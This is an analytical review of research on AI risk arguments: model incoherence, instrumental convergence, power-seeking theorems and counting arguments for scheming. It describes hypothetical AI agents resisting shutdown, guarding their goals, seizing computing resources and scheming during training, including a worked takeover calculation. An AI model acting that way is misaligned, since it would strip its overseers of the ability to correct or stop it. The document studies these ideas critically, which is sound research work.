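Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the team calls that rise noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that minimizes a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers cut variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is easy with exam questions, but a system acting in the world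 often can't do it because it can't undo its first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

That conclusion drew several objections. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper shifts from the technical meaning of "incoherence" to the everyday one, and that the experiments couldn't have supported conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results. One commenter on the post noted that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are becoming incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

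Another critic asked Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, to consider a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99 percent of that model's error is variance. The critic did not find this reassuring, but Sohl-Dickstein replied that it seemed a much better position to be in. He added that he expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

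He is right that a measurement can correct a thought experiment, but this measurement also needs a bridge principle. Nearly all the tasks had a known correct answer, and the team saw no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Random errors on a physics question are weak evidence about whether a system with a mistaken goal would pursue it steadily. The safety questions are more relevant. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, though the team chose that example for its unusually high variance.

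### Why the findings can all be true

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, although they seem to disagree about whether capable models are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues averaged repeated answers before checking whether they formed a ranking, and the random-utility model treats the remaining inconsistency as variance. Hägele and colleagues studied that kind of inconsistency directly. The tasks also differ, since a one-letter reply leaves little room for errors to build up, while a software repair may take dozens of actions. The same model could rank outcomes consistently and still act inconsistently on a long task.

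The forced-choice results support the claim that more capable systems have more nearly transitive preferences, at least in what they say. This fits Grace's suggestion that something pushes AI towards coherence, but no one in these experiments exploited the models' inconsistencies, so the results don't show that the cause is pressure to avoid losses. The variance results are evidence against a stronger version of the coherence claim, that capable systems will reliably carry out long plans in service of one goal. Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence against treating a questionnaire as a guide to motives. None of the three studies tests the coherence theorems, which are not about language models.

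A model isn't dangerous just because a utility function fits its choices well. In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models tended to assign lower utility to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. They also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed. That is more worrying, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

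People who expect future AI to be a maximizer can answer that these experiments tested the wrong systems. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) accepts that language models trained to imitate people don't look like maximizers of any kind. But developers now train reasoning models to get correct answers in fields such as mathematics, which resembles the training that produced AlphaZero, the board-game program known for its alien style of play. More of this training could weaken the human-like tendencies that come from imitation.

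The reply is plausible, and *The Hot Mess of AI* answers only part of it. The paper mainly tested models that were already reasoning models, and they still made inconsistent errors on long tasks, but they date from 2025 and developers have trained later systems more heavily. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that if the training objective is wrong, greater capability would shrink both the variance and the gap between the model's behaviour and that objective, so that most of the remaining error would come from the objective itself.

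## Instrumental convergence, from what helps a goal to what an agent will do

A system with the wrong goal need not be dangerous, so proponents of the argument for AI risk have to explain why even a robot that cares only about chess would do serious damage. They rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same few means help achieve many different goals.

### The chess robot

The chess robot comes from Steve Omohundro's talk on *The Basic AI Drives*, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). If the robot is switched off, it plays no more games, which is a terrible outcome by its own values. Omohundro said it "will resist being turned off" and will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy, and the robot has no built-in concern for the people it takes them from.

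Omohundro also argued that a machine will guard its utility function. If an arsonist could turn a book-loving machine into one that wants to burn books, the change would be very bad for the machine's present goal, so the machine will try to prevent it. He allowed a few exceptions. In a conflict, for instance, an agent might gain by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting its opponent know, because this would make its threats credible.

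Omohundro was as confident in the 2008 paper as in the talk, writing that these drives "will appear" in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. But he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which limits the forecast to systems whose designers fail to counteract it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote instead that if your goal is to play good chess and you can't play when turned off, you "should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This logic is simple, but it shows only what would serve the robot's goal, and a forecast also needs the premise that the robot will do what serves its goal.

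In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form. His convergent means include survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He wrote that obtaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying that" they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". "Likely" is weaker than Omohundro's "will", but Bostrom inferred what agents will probably do from what would help them.

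### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves of Bostrom's sentence and adds a stronger claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, the three claims are:

1. **Goal realization.** Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
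3. **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Suppose a nurse wants to travel, help her brother and retire early. A million dollars would help with all three, but it doesn't follow that she will try to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. To predict that the nurse will pursue the million, we also need a premise about what she would have to give up and how likely she is to succeed.

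Even if the nurse does want more money and starts working night shifts, we wouldn't expect her to rob a bank. Thorstad says that he hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a robbery, we would also have to assume that the nurse cares too little about such things for them to stop her. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals if it gives even modest weight to the welfare of their people.

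Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent system could acquire resources and technology with far fewer drawbacks than humans face. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. He is only partly right, because greater ability can shorten the work and raise the chance of success whatever the agent wants, though it doesn't affect how much the agent minds doing the work.

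Proponents usually base the premise for catastrophic pursuit on misalignment, the possibility that a system's goals differ from those its developers intended. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but even a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Catastrophe requires a system that gives little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. He notes that many known cases of misaligned goals involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened.

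His own evidence that capable systems will do better is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection but, like the answers to the preference questionnaires, doesn't show what it would do while working towards a goal.

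### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests goal pursuit with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. He lists every way the world might turn out, calls each one a "world", and gives each a number for how well it satisfies her. Any assignment of numbers is a possible set of desires. To draw her desires at random, he requires that:

- we expect her to like every world equally well;
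- she is as likely to like a given world more than expected as to like it less, by any given amount;
- learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that in a one-off decision between any two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If she can either seize a power station or leave it alone, she is equally likely to do either.

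With three or more options the odds can be uneven, and Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. For this result he also assumes that the numbers follow a bell curve. The spread in our estimate of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … ),

where each *p* is the probability that the act leads to a particular world. If an act leads to one world for certain, this comes to 1. If it has four equally likely results, it comes to √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2, because worlds she likes and worlds she dislikes tend to cancel out. Suppose Sia has one certain act and two acts of the four-result kind, with no results in common. The certain act will be her favourite about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent. It will also be her least favourite about 40 percent of the time.

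Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires in a way that would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she likes better. If she changes them, she gets the world in which she has new desires and chooses *a*. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

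Sia is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered one prize a day for five days, knows all five in advance, and ends the game by taking one. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so if each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80 percent chance that she waits.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better thinking. Sia may even leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. Gallow separates survival from having more choices with an example in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if she lives. With random desires, she is more likely to play. The example works only because the safe option ends the game. Outside such games, an agent usually has to survive to keep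 making choices, so a bias towards having more choices will favour survival more often than the example suggests.

He gives two further reasons to think that the biases fall short of Bostrom's thesis. First, "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. Second, the biases may not favour harming people. Other agents force decisions on us, so a world without humans might leave Sia with fewer choices. Human resistance is also unpredictable, so an attack could leave more to chance than the alternatives.

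The bias towards keeping desires is the closest to Omohundro's argument, and Gallow accepts that it might lead Sia to stop people shutting her down to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, since accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, disputes even this. It argues that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep a goal, because dropping a goal is not itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Gallow's result avoids this objection by assuming that Sia judges the future by her present desires. Whether an actual system would do so depends on how it works.

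### Tarsney's decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and Thorstad by trying to state precisely what is right about the instrumental convergence thesis. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree that branches at each choice or chance event, with each path ending in an outcome. A complete plan for moving through the tree gives each outcome a probability, so each plan amounts to a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

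Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for this. He treats the agent's utility function as drawn at random, but under weaker assumptions than Gallow's. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, so the draw favours no outcome. The draw must not rule out any range of utility functions, and the chance that the agent likes all outcomes equally must be zero. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

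He then tries four definitions of power. Each compares two paths and asks how a random agent would choose between them.

| The more powerful path offers | The random agent is |
|---|---|
| Every lottery on the other path, and more | More likely to take it |
| A range that extends beyond the other path's in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| A copy of the other path's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to take it |
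| A range that extends beyond such a copy in every direction | More likely to take it |

The traveller with three possible destinations illustrates the first two rows. Suppose one path lets her choose between London and Singapore and the other leads only to Singapore. If she prefers London, she takes the first path. If she prefers Singapore, the paths are equally good and she picks one at random. If we ignore ties, she is equally likely to prefer either city, so she takes the more powerful path 75 percent of the time.

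Now suppose one path gives each city a one-third chance, while the other lets her choose one city to have a 40 percent chance and leaves the other two at 30 percent each. Unless she likes all three equally, she is better off on the second path.

Relabelling weakens the result because extra options may be no use. Suppose a traveller must choose between two paths. The first gives her a ticket with a 1/2 chance of London, 1/3 of Singapore and 1/6 of Cairo. The second lets her choose between two tickets, one with a 1/3 chance of London, 1/2 of Singapore and 1/6 of Cairo, and the other with a 1/6 chance of London, 2/3 of Singapore and 1/6 of Cairo. The second path is more powerful by the relabelled definition, since swapping London and Singapore turns one of its tickets into the ticket on the first path. But she takes the first path if she prefers London to Singapore and the second if she prefers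 Singapore, so she is equally likely to take either.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved related theorems earlier for Markov decision processes, but those depend on more specific assumptions about the agent's goals and situation. Tarsney's version covers some of the items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so survival is the more powerful option if the agent could have got that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney admits that both cases involve some idealization, and the case for resources involves more.

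Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power is defined as an ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, it is worth having only in the way that birthday candles with no downside are. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent will risk. If the traveller values London at 1, Singapore at 0.5 and Cairo at 0, an equal chance of each city is worth 0.50 to her, and a lottery that raises the chance of London to 40 percent is worth 0.55. She would accept up to a 9 percent risk of going straight to Cairo to get the better lottery. If she valued London and Singapore both at 1, she would accept less than 5 percent. The theorem guarantees that she will accept some risk, but how much depends on her goals.

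### Why power cannot rank every option

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then none of the four definitions may apply. Tarsney proves that no better definition could fill all the gaps. With three cities, his proof compares these two paths:

- **Veto.** The traveller rules out one city and has an equal chance of the other two.
- **Boost.** She picks one city and has a 60 percent chance of going there, with 20 percent for each of the others.

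If she would love two of the cities and hate the third, the veto is worth 1 to her and the boost 0.8. If she would love only one, the veto is worth 0.5 and the boost 0.6. So she prefers the veto when she is easy to please, since it protects her from the worst outcome, and the boost when she is hard to please, since she then needs a better chance of the best one. No single ranking of the two options by power can predict both choices, even though neither case assumes anything about which city she prefers.

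Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have the best possible prospects whatever its utility function, and being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more if future systems have a good chance of gaining that much power than if they live among many rivals, as people do now. Among rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Even a system with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power may not try if its prospects are already excellent or if trying would require large sacrifices.

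An agent can have such power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the conditions for that to future work.

### What Gallow and Tarsney disagree about

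Gallow's and Tarsney's theorems don't contradict each other, and much of the difference between them comes from how they count outcomes. Gallow lets Sia care about how a result comes about, so a world in which she seizes a power station and then calculates digits of π differs from one in which she only calculates them. No two acts can then lead to the same world, so Tarsney's first two definitions of power, which require one path to offer every outcome the other offers, never apply. Tarsney lets different paths end in the same outcome, so his traveller loses nothing by having London as an extra option.

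The models give similar results where they overlap. Waiting for the later prizes offers a relabelled copy of taking the first one, plus further options, so Tarsney's theory also implies that a random agent is at least as likely to wait as to take the first prize. Gallow's extra assumptions can settle cases that Tarsney leaves open. For example, if the utilities of the three cities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the traveller chooses the veto over the boost two times in three.

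Which definition fits better depends on what an actual system cares about. A system that cares almost entirely about results is closer to Tarsney's agent, while one that also cares how it gets them, perhaps because it learned from human writing that theft is wrong, is closer to Gallow's. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power and suggests that, if we are ignorant of their preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely. That is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but, as Goertzel objected, human intentions and training shape the goals of real systems.

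Suppose a theorem-proving system could try to take over a large computing centre. It values its present prospects at 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome. Success would be worth 0.9 and failure, after which its owners would shut it down, 0. If it maximizes expected utility, it tries only when its chance of success, *q*, satisfies

*q* × 0.9 > 0.6,

which means a chance above 67 percent. If its present prospects were worth 0.85, it would need more than 94 percent, and if they were worth 0.1, just over 11 percent. If it also minded taking the centre from people enough to reduce the value of success to 0.55, then with present prospects of 0.6 it would never try. Both theories agree on this arithmetic and neither supplies the numbers, so a forecaster has to find out how satisfied the system is with what it has, what it thinks its chances are, and how much it minds harming people.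 The forecaster also needs evidence that the system maximizes anything at all.

The charge against RAND therefore applies to sceptics too. Someone who cites Gallow's theorem to show that a superintelligent system is no more likely to seize a power station than to leave it alone relies on the bridge principle that the system's desires resemble a random draw in which every world is independent of every other. Gallow grants the random draw to Bostrom for the sake of argument and ends by calling for empirical work on what, if anything, future systems will want. Thorstad reads Gallow's result as showing that nobody can establish dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about the agents, but ruling it out also requires such assumptions.

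## The power-seeking theorems

Before Gallow and Tarsney, computer scientists had proved theorems about what most goals imply in reinforcement learning. Turner, Smith and colleagues wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected capable agents to seek power and others who thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. The final version, published in 2021, proves that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Whether this tells us anything about real AI systems depends mainly on what "optimal" and "most" mean in the theorem.

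### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. The agent collects a reward in each state it visits, and later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total. They treat such policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

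In the main example, an agent at a junction has three moves. One shuts it down permanently. Another leads to a room on the left with two spots, only one of which the agent can stay in. The third leads to a room on the right with two spots, and the agent can stay in either. The agent can't return to the junction.

They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If *V*(*s*) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, then

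power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)).

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward at every step, so the formula gives the average of a single draw, 1/2. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the spot on the left where it can stay has a power of 7/12, because if the agent prefers the other spot on the left, it can be there only every second step.

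Under this definition, an action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does. The definition assumes that the agent can find its best policy, which has odd results. For example, a person buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues offer a variant that counts only the policies an agent knows about.

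### Shutdown against a choice of endings

A simpler case shows where the tendency comes from. One action leads to shutdown and the other to a choice of *n* end states, and only the end state counts. The rewards of all *n* + 1 endings, including shutdown, are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have no chance of occurring. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and continuing is optimal with probability

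*n* / (*n* + 1).

This is 2/3 for two end states, 9/10 for nine and 99/100 for 99. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, but the agent's discount rate does. An agent with a discount rate of 0 cares only about the next state, so the number of end states beyond it has no effect on its choice.

Turner and colleagues' own theorems don't need a random draw. They take a reward function and consider every way of swapping its numbers between states. Suppose a robot can end up shut down, in the kitchen or in the study, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

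| Shutdown | Kitchen | Study | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Continue |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Continue |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Continue |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Continue |

Continuing is best in four cases out of six. If a reward function makes shutdown strictly best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so in any such count, at least as many functions favour continuing as favour shutdown. The general theorem requires that the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, once we relabel the states.

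Here, "most reward functions" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. This allows a tie. It also counts every rearrangement equally, although Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

### When designers choose the reward

Now suppose the robot's designers want it to accept shutdown. The other endings still have random rewards between 0 and 1, but the designers give shutdown a reward of 2. Continuing is then never optimal, however many endings there are. If they give shutdown only 0.9, continuing is optimal whenever at least one other ending beats 0.9, which has a probability of

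1 − 0.9^*n*.

If each ending other than shutdown has an independent 10 percent chance of a higher reward than shutdown, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two such endings and more than 99.99 percent with a hundred. So a large number of options still matters if the designers leave the other rewards to chance, but not if they can keep all of them below the reward for shutdown.

All of this is consistent with the theorem. With two other endings, two-thirds of the rearrangements of the designers' numbers still favour continuing. But the agent in the model optimizes the original arrangement, which the designers chose.

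Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, and designers have certainly made mistakes, as with the boat that steered in circles. But how often designers would fail is an empirical question that we can't answer by counting rearrangements.

### Loops, reversible moves and chance

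Few environments contain the exact copies that this theorem requires. Turner and colleagues therefore proved another theorem for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. That average depends only on the loop the agent ends up in, such as staying in one spot or moving back and forth between two. If one set of loops includes a relabelled copy of another, then under mild conditions most reward functions favour ending up in the first set. This theorem covers many more environments, such as the video game Pac-Man, where moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen and moving away leaves thousands of possible loops.

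The wider theorem concerns where an agent ends up more than how it gets there. A robot will tend not to stay forever in any one spot in a room, but it may well pass through that spot. It can't pass through shutdown, however, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to go there at all.

An agent may do better by passing up power. Someone who wants to buy bread can reach more places from the airport than from her street corner, but going there first wastes time unless she also wants to fly. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This shows that their claim isn't true by definition and that the optimal action isn't always the one that seeks power.

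Reversible actions change power very little. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the power of those states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, or 0.01 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. The results therefore apply most strongly when a choice is irreversible, as shutdown is in the model, and less so when operators pause a system at night and restart it in the morning.

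Chance can also break the symmetry. Suppose one action leads to the kitchen with a probability of 70 percent and otherwise to the study, while another lets the agent choose between a 69 percent and a 31 percent chance of the kitchen, again with the study as the alternative. Relabelling the rooms can't turn either of the second action's lotteries into the first action's, so the theorem doesn't apply, though the situation is almost symmetrical. Turner and colleagues left such cases to future work. One of Tarsney's definitions of power covers some of them because it doesn't require copies.

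### Agents that don't optimize

Trained systems rarely have optimal policies in complicated environments, and they often can't observe everything that matters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, is retargetable if swapping parts of the setting can redirect its choice from one group of outcomes to another.

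Suppose Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If his utility function makes death best, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry sends him to the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple sends him to the apple. Each utility function that leads to death thus has two counterparts that lead to survival. No two of these functions share a counterpart, so at least twice as many utility functions lead to survival as to death. In general, if *n* swaps work this way, the ratio is at least *n* to 1.

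A procedure can be retargetable without choosing the best outcome. One that always picks the worst outcome qualifies, and so does one that ignores its setting and picks among the three endings at random. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable. Including the random procedure makes the theorem broad, but it also shows how little "seeking power" can mean here, since that procedure survives two-thirds of the time only because two of the three endings require survival.

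Turner and Tadepalli then consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. They ask whether a training algorithm would produce a player that leaves the first room. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the room under any of the rewards they considered, so swapping rewards couldn't make it leave. A better algorithm might learn to reach the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If that algorithm produces a player that stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards leads the algorithm to produce one that leaves.

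They conclude that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to train agents that seek power. Their analysis of the game is only partly formal, and they describe its extension to real-world agents as speculation. Still, the analysis gives a reason, which the first paper lacked, why the tendency might appear only as training improves. A system that can't learn how to avoid shutdown won't avoid it, whatever its reward function favours.

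But "most" still refers to settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli themselves list cases in which their results give no cause for concern, such as when the AI's goals match human interests or its decisions aren't retargetable.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theorem. They accept that training shapes an agent's goals, but point out that many different goals may be consistent with the same training. In the game CoinRun, developers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behavior in training fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

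Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and they assume that the agent learns one of these functions as its goal. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or continue. During training, it never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so Krakovna and Kramar can swap the rewards of those states when applying the theorem without affecting the fit to the training data.

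In this model, the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state that the agent can occupy at every step is worth ten times its reward, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Shutdown is therefore optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that state's. Swapping the two rewards then makes continuing better. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

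The fraction matches the one in the simple example because both come from counting swaps. But some of the assumptions favour staying active. Rewards are never negative, so the agent can't be penalised for continuing. It receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it keeps receiving that reward. The agent also can't return from the new situation to anything it saw in training. If developers trained it on shutdown itself, the reward for shutdown would no longer be free to vary.

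Krakovna and Kramar list these simplifications and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. The most important is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. This assumption lets them convert a fraction of goals into a probability that a trained agent avoids shutdown, but they offer no evidence for it.

### Thorstad's objections

One of Thorstad's three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems in the argument for catastrophe is that they shift the premise. The argument depends on agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, while the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could keep its options open to be in the best possible position to save whales. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that will tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would reduce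 its options. They also suggest, but only as a conjecture, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

The objection is sound, but a system that reliably prevented its own shutdown would be dangerous even if it had no larger aims, such as world domination, because switching a system off is an obvious remedy if it misbehaves.

He next objects that the threat may be easy to fix. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. It might count sheep up to a hundred in one state and up to a thousand in another. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in every room, so the theorem now favours entering it. In the simple example with independent rewards, replacing shutdown with eight dream states and keeping the two other endings raises the chance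 that the agent gives up the outside world from one-third to 80 percent.

A defender could accept this result, but then developers could easily make agents harmless. Or she could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all similar and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but points out that accepting it means abandoning the method of counting states. If eight dream states count as one, we also need to know how many states the rooms should count as.

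Dreamland works as an objection to the counting. The theorem's result depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities, and the right division depends on what the agent cares about, which the theorem was supposed to let us ignore. Dreamland isn't a serious safety proposal, because developers can't make a system care about distinctions between dreams just by adding them to a diagram.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can't infer how an agent with its actual values will behave from how it would behave if those values were rearranged. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, more of the possible rearrangements would lead him to commit a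 crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

He thinks the most natural defence is that slightly different training could easily have given an agent the rearranged values. But the theorem doesn't model training, so this needs separate evidence. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the paper, makes the related complaint that a result that assumes nothing about designers' choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgment.

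Thorstad is right that we can't derive the probability from the count. He also suggests that a superintelligent agent could learn enough morality, even from imperfect training, that it would rather shut itself down than disempower humanity, but his example of the old lady doesn't show this.

### From "most" to "likely"

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is more careful about this step in some places than in others. It says that its results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, but also that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The second claim requires agents' reward functions to be at least roughly typical of all the rearrangements.

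A separate argument about scheming has a similar step. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith observed that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve that goal. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

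Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument for the false conclusion that training should almost always produce a neural network that overfits, meaning one that does well on its training examples but fails on new ones. The argument is that a network that succeeds on new examples must compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them, so there are "more" ways to overfit.

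They use the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 problems. A function chosen at random from all those that answer these 992 correctly has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any other problem right. But actual networks learn to add. By the same reasoning, wider networks should do worse because they can represent more functions, but they usually do better.

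Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, so the failure isn't due to a shortage of bad networks. These were often close to the networks that ordinary training produces, which reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data. Training evidently doesn't sample evenly from the functions that fit the training data.

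Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a 50 percent chance, and Dreamland relies on the same weakness.

### Counting weights instead of functions

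Turner (2024) writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid. But Hubinger said he had always been counting parameterizations (settings of a network's weights) or using a prior that favours short computer programs.

The difference between counting functions and counting weight settings matters because many settings can produce the same function. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. It can compute three functions: *x*, −*x* and a constant 0. If we count functions, each makes up one-third of the total. But if we count settings, five of the nine produce the constant 0, because one zero weight is enough, while two produce *x* and two produce −*x*. On this view, simpler functions also tend to have more settings in real networks. Counting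 settings can therefore predict that networks will generalize, so the parallel with overfitting no longer refutes the method.

Hubinger's version corrects the form of the argument, but Turner replied that to apply it to scheming, someone would have to estimate how much of the space of weights produces schemers. No one has made that estimate, and Turner reports that Hubinger agrees nobody understands the space well enough to do so effectively. Turner considers the prior over computer programs even less relevant to neural networks than a count of functions.

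Defenders of the counting argument have a better reply to the parallel itself. Tests on new examples can expose a network that overfits, but a capable schemer would pass them because correct answers would be part of its plan. Good results on new addition problems therefore don't show why a system behaves well. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that almost every goal fits the training data for this reason, if the system understands its situation well enough to scheme. The commenter conceded that counting adds negligible evidence if scheming of this kind is unrealistic for other reasons.

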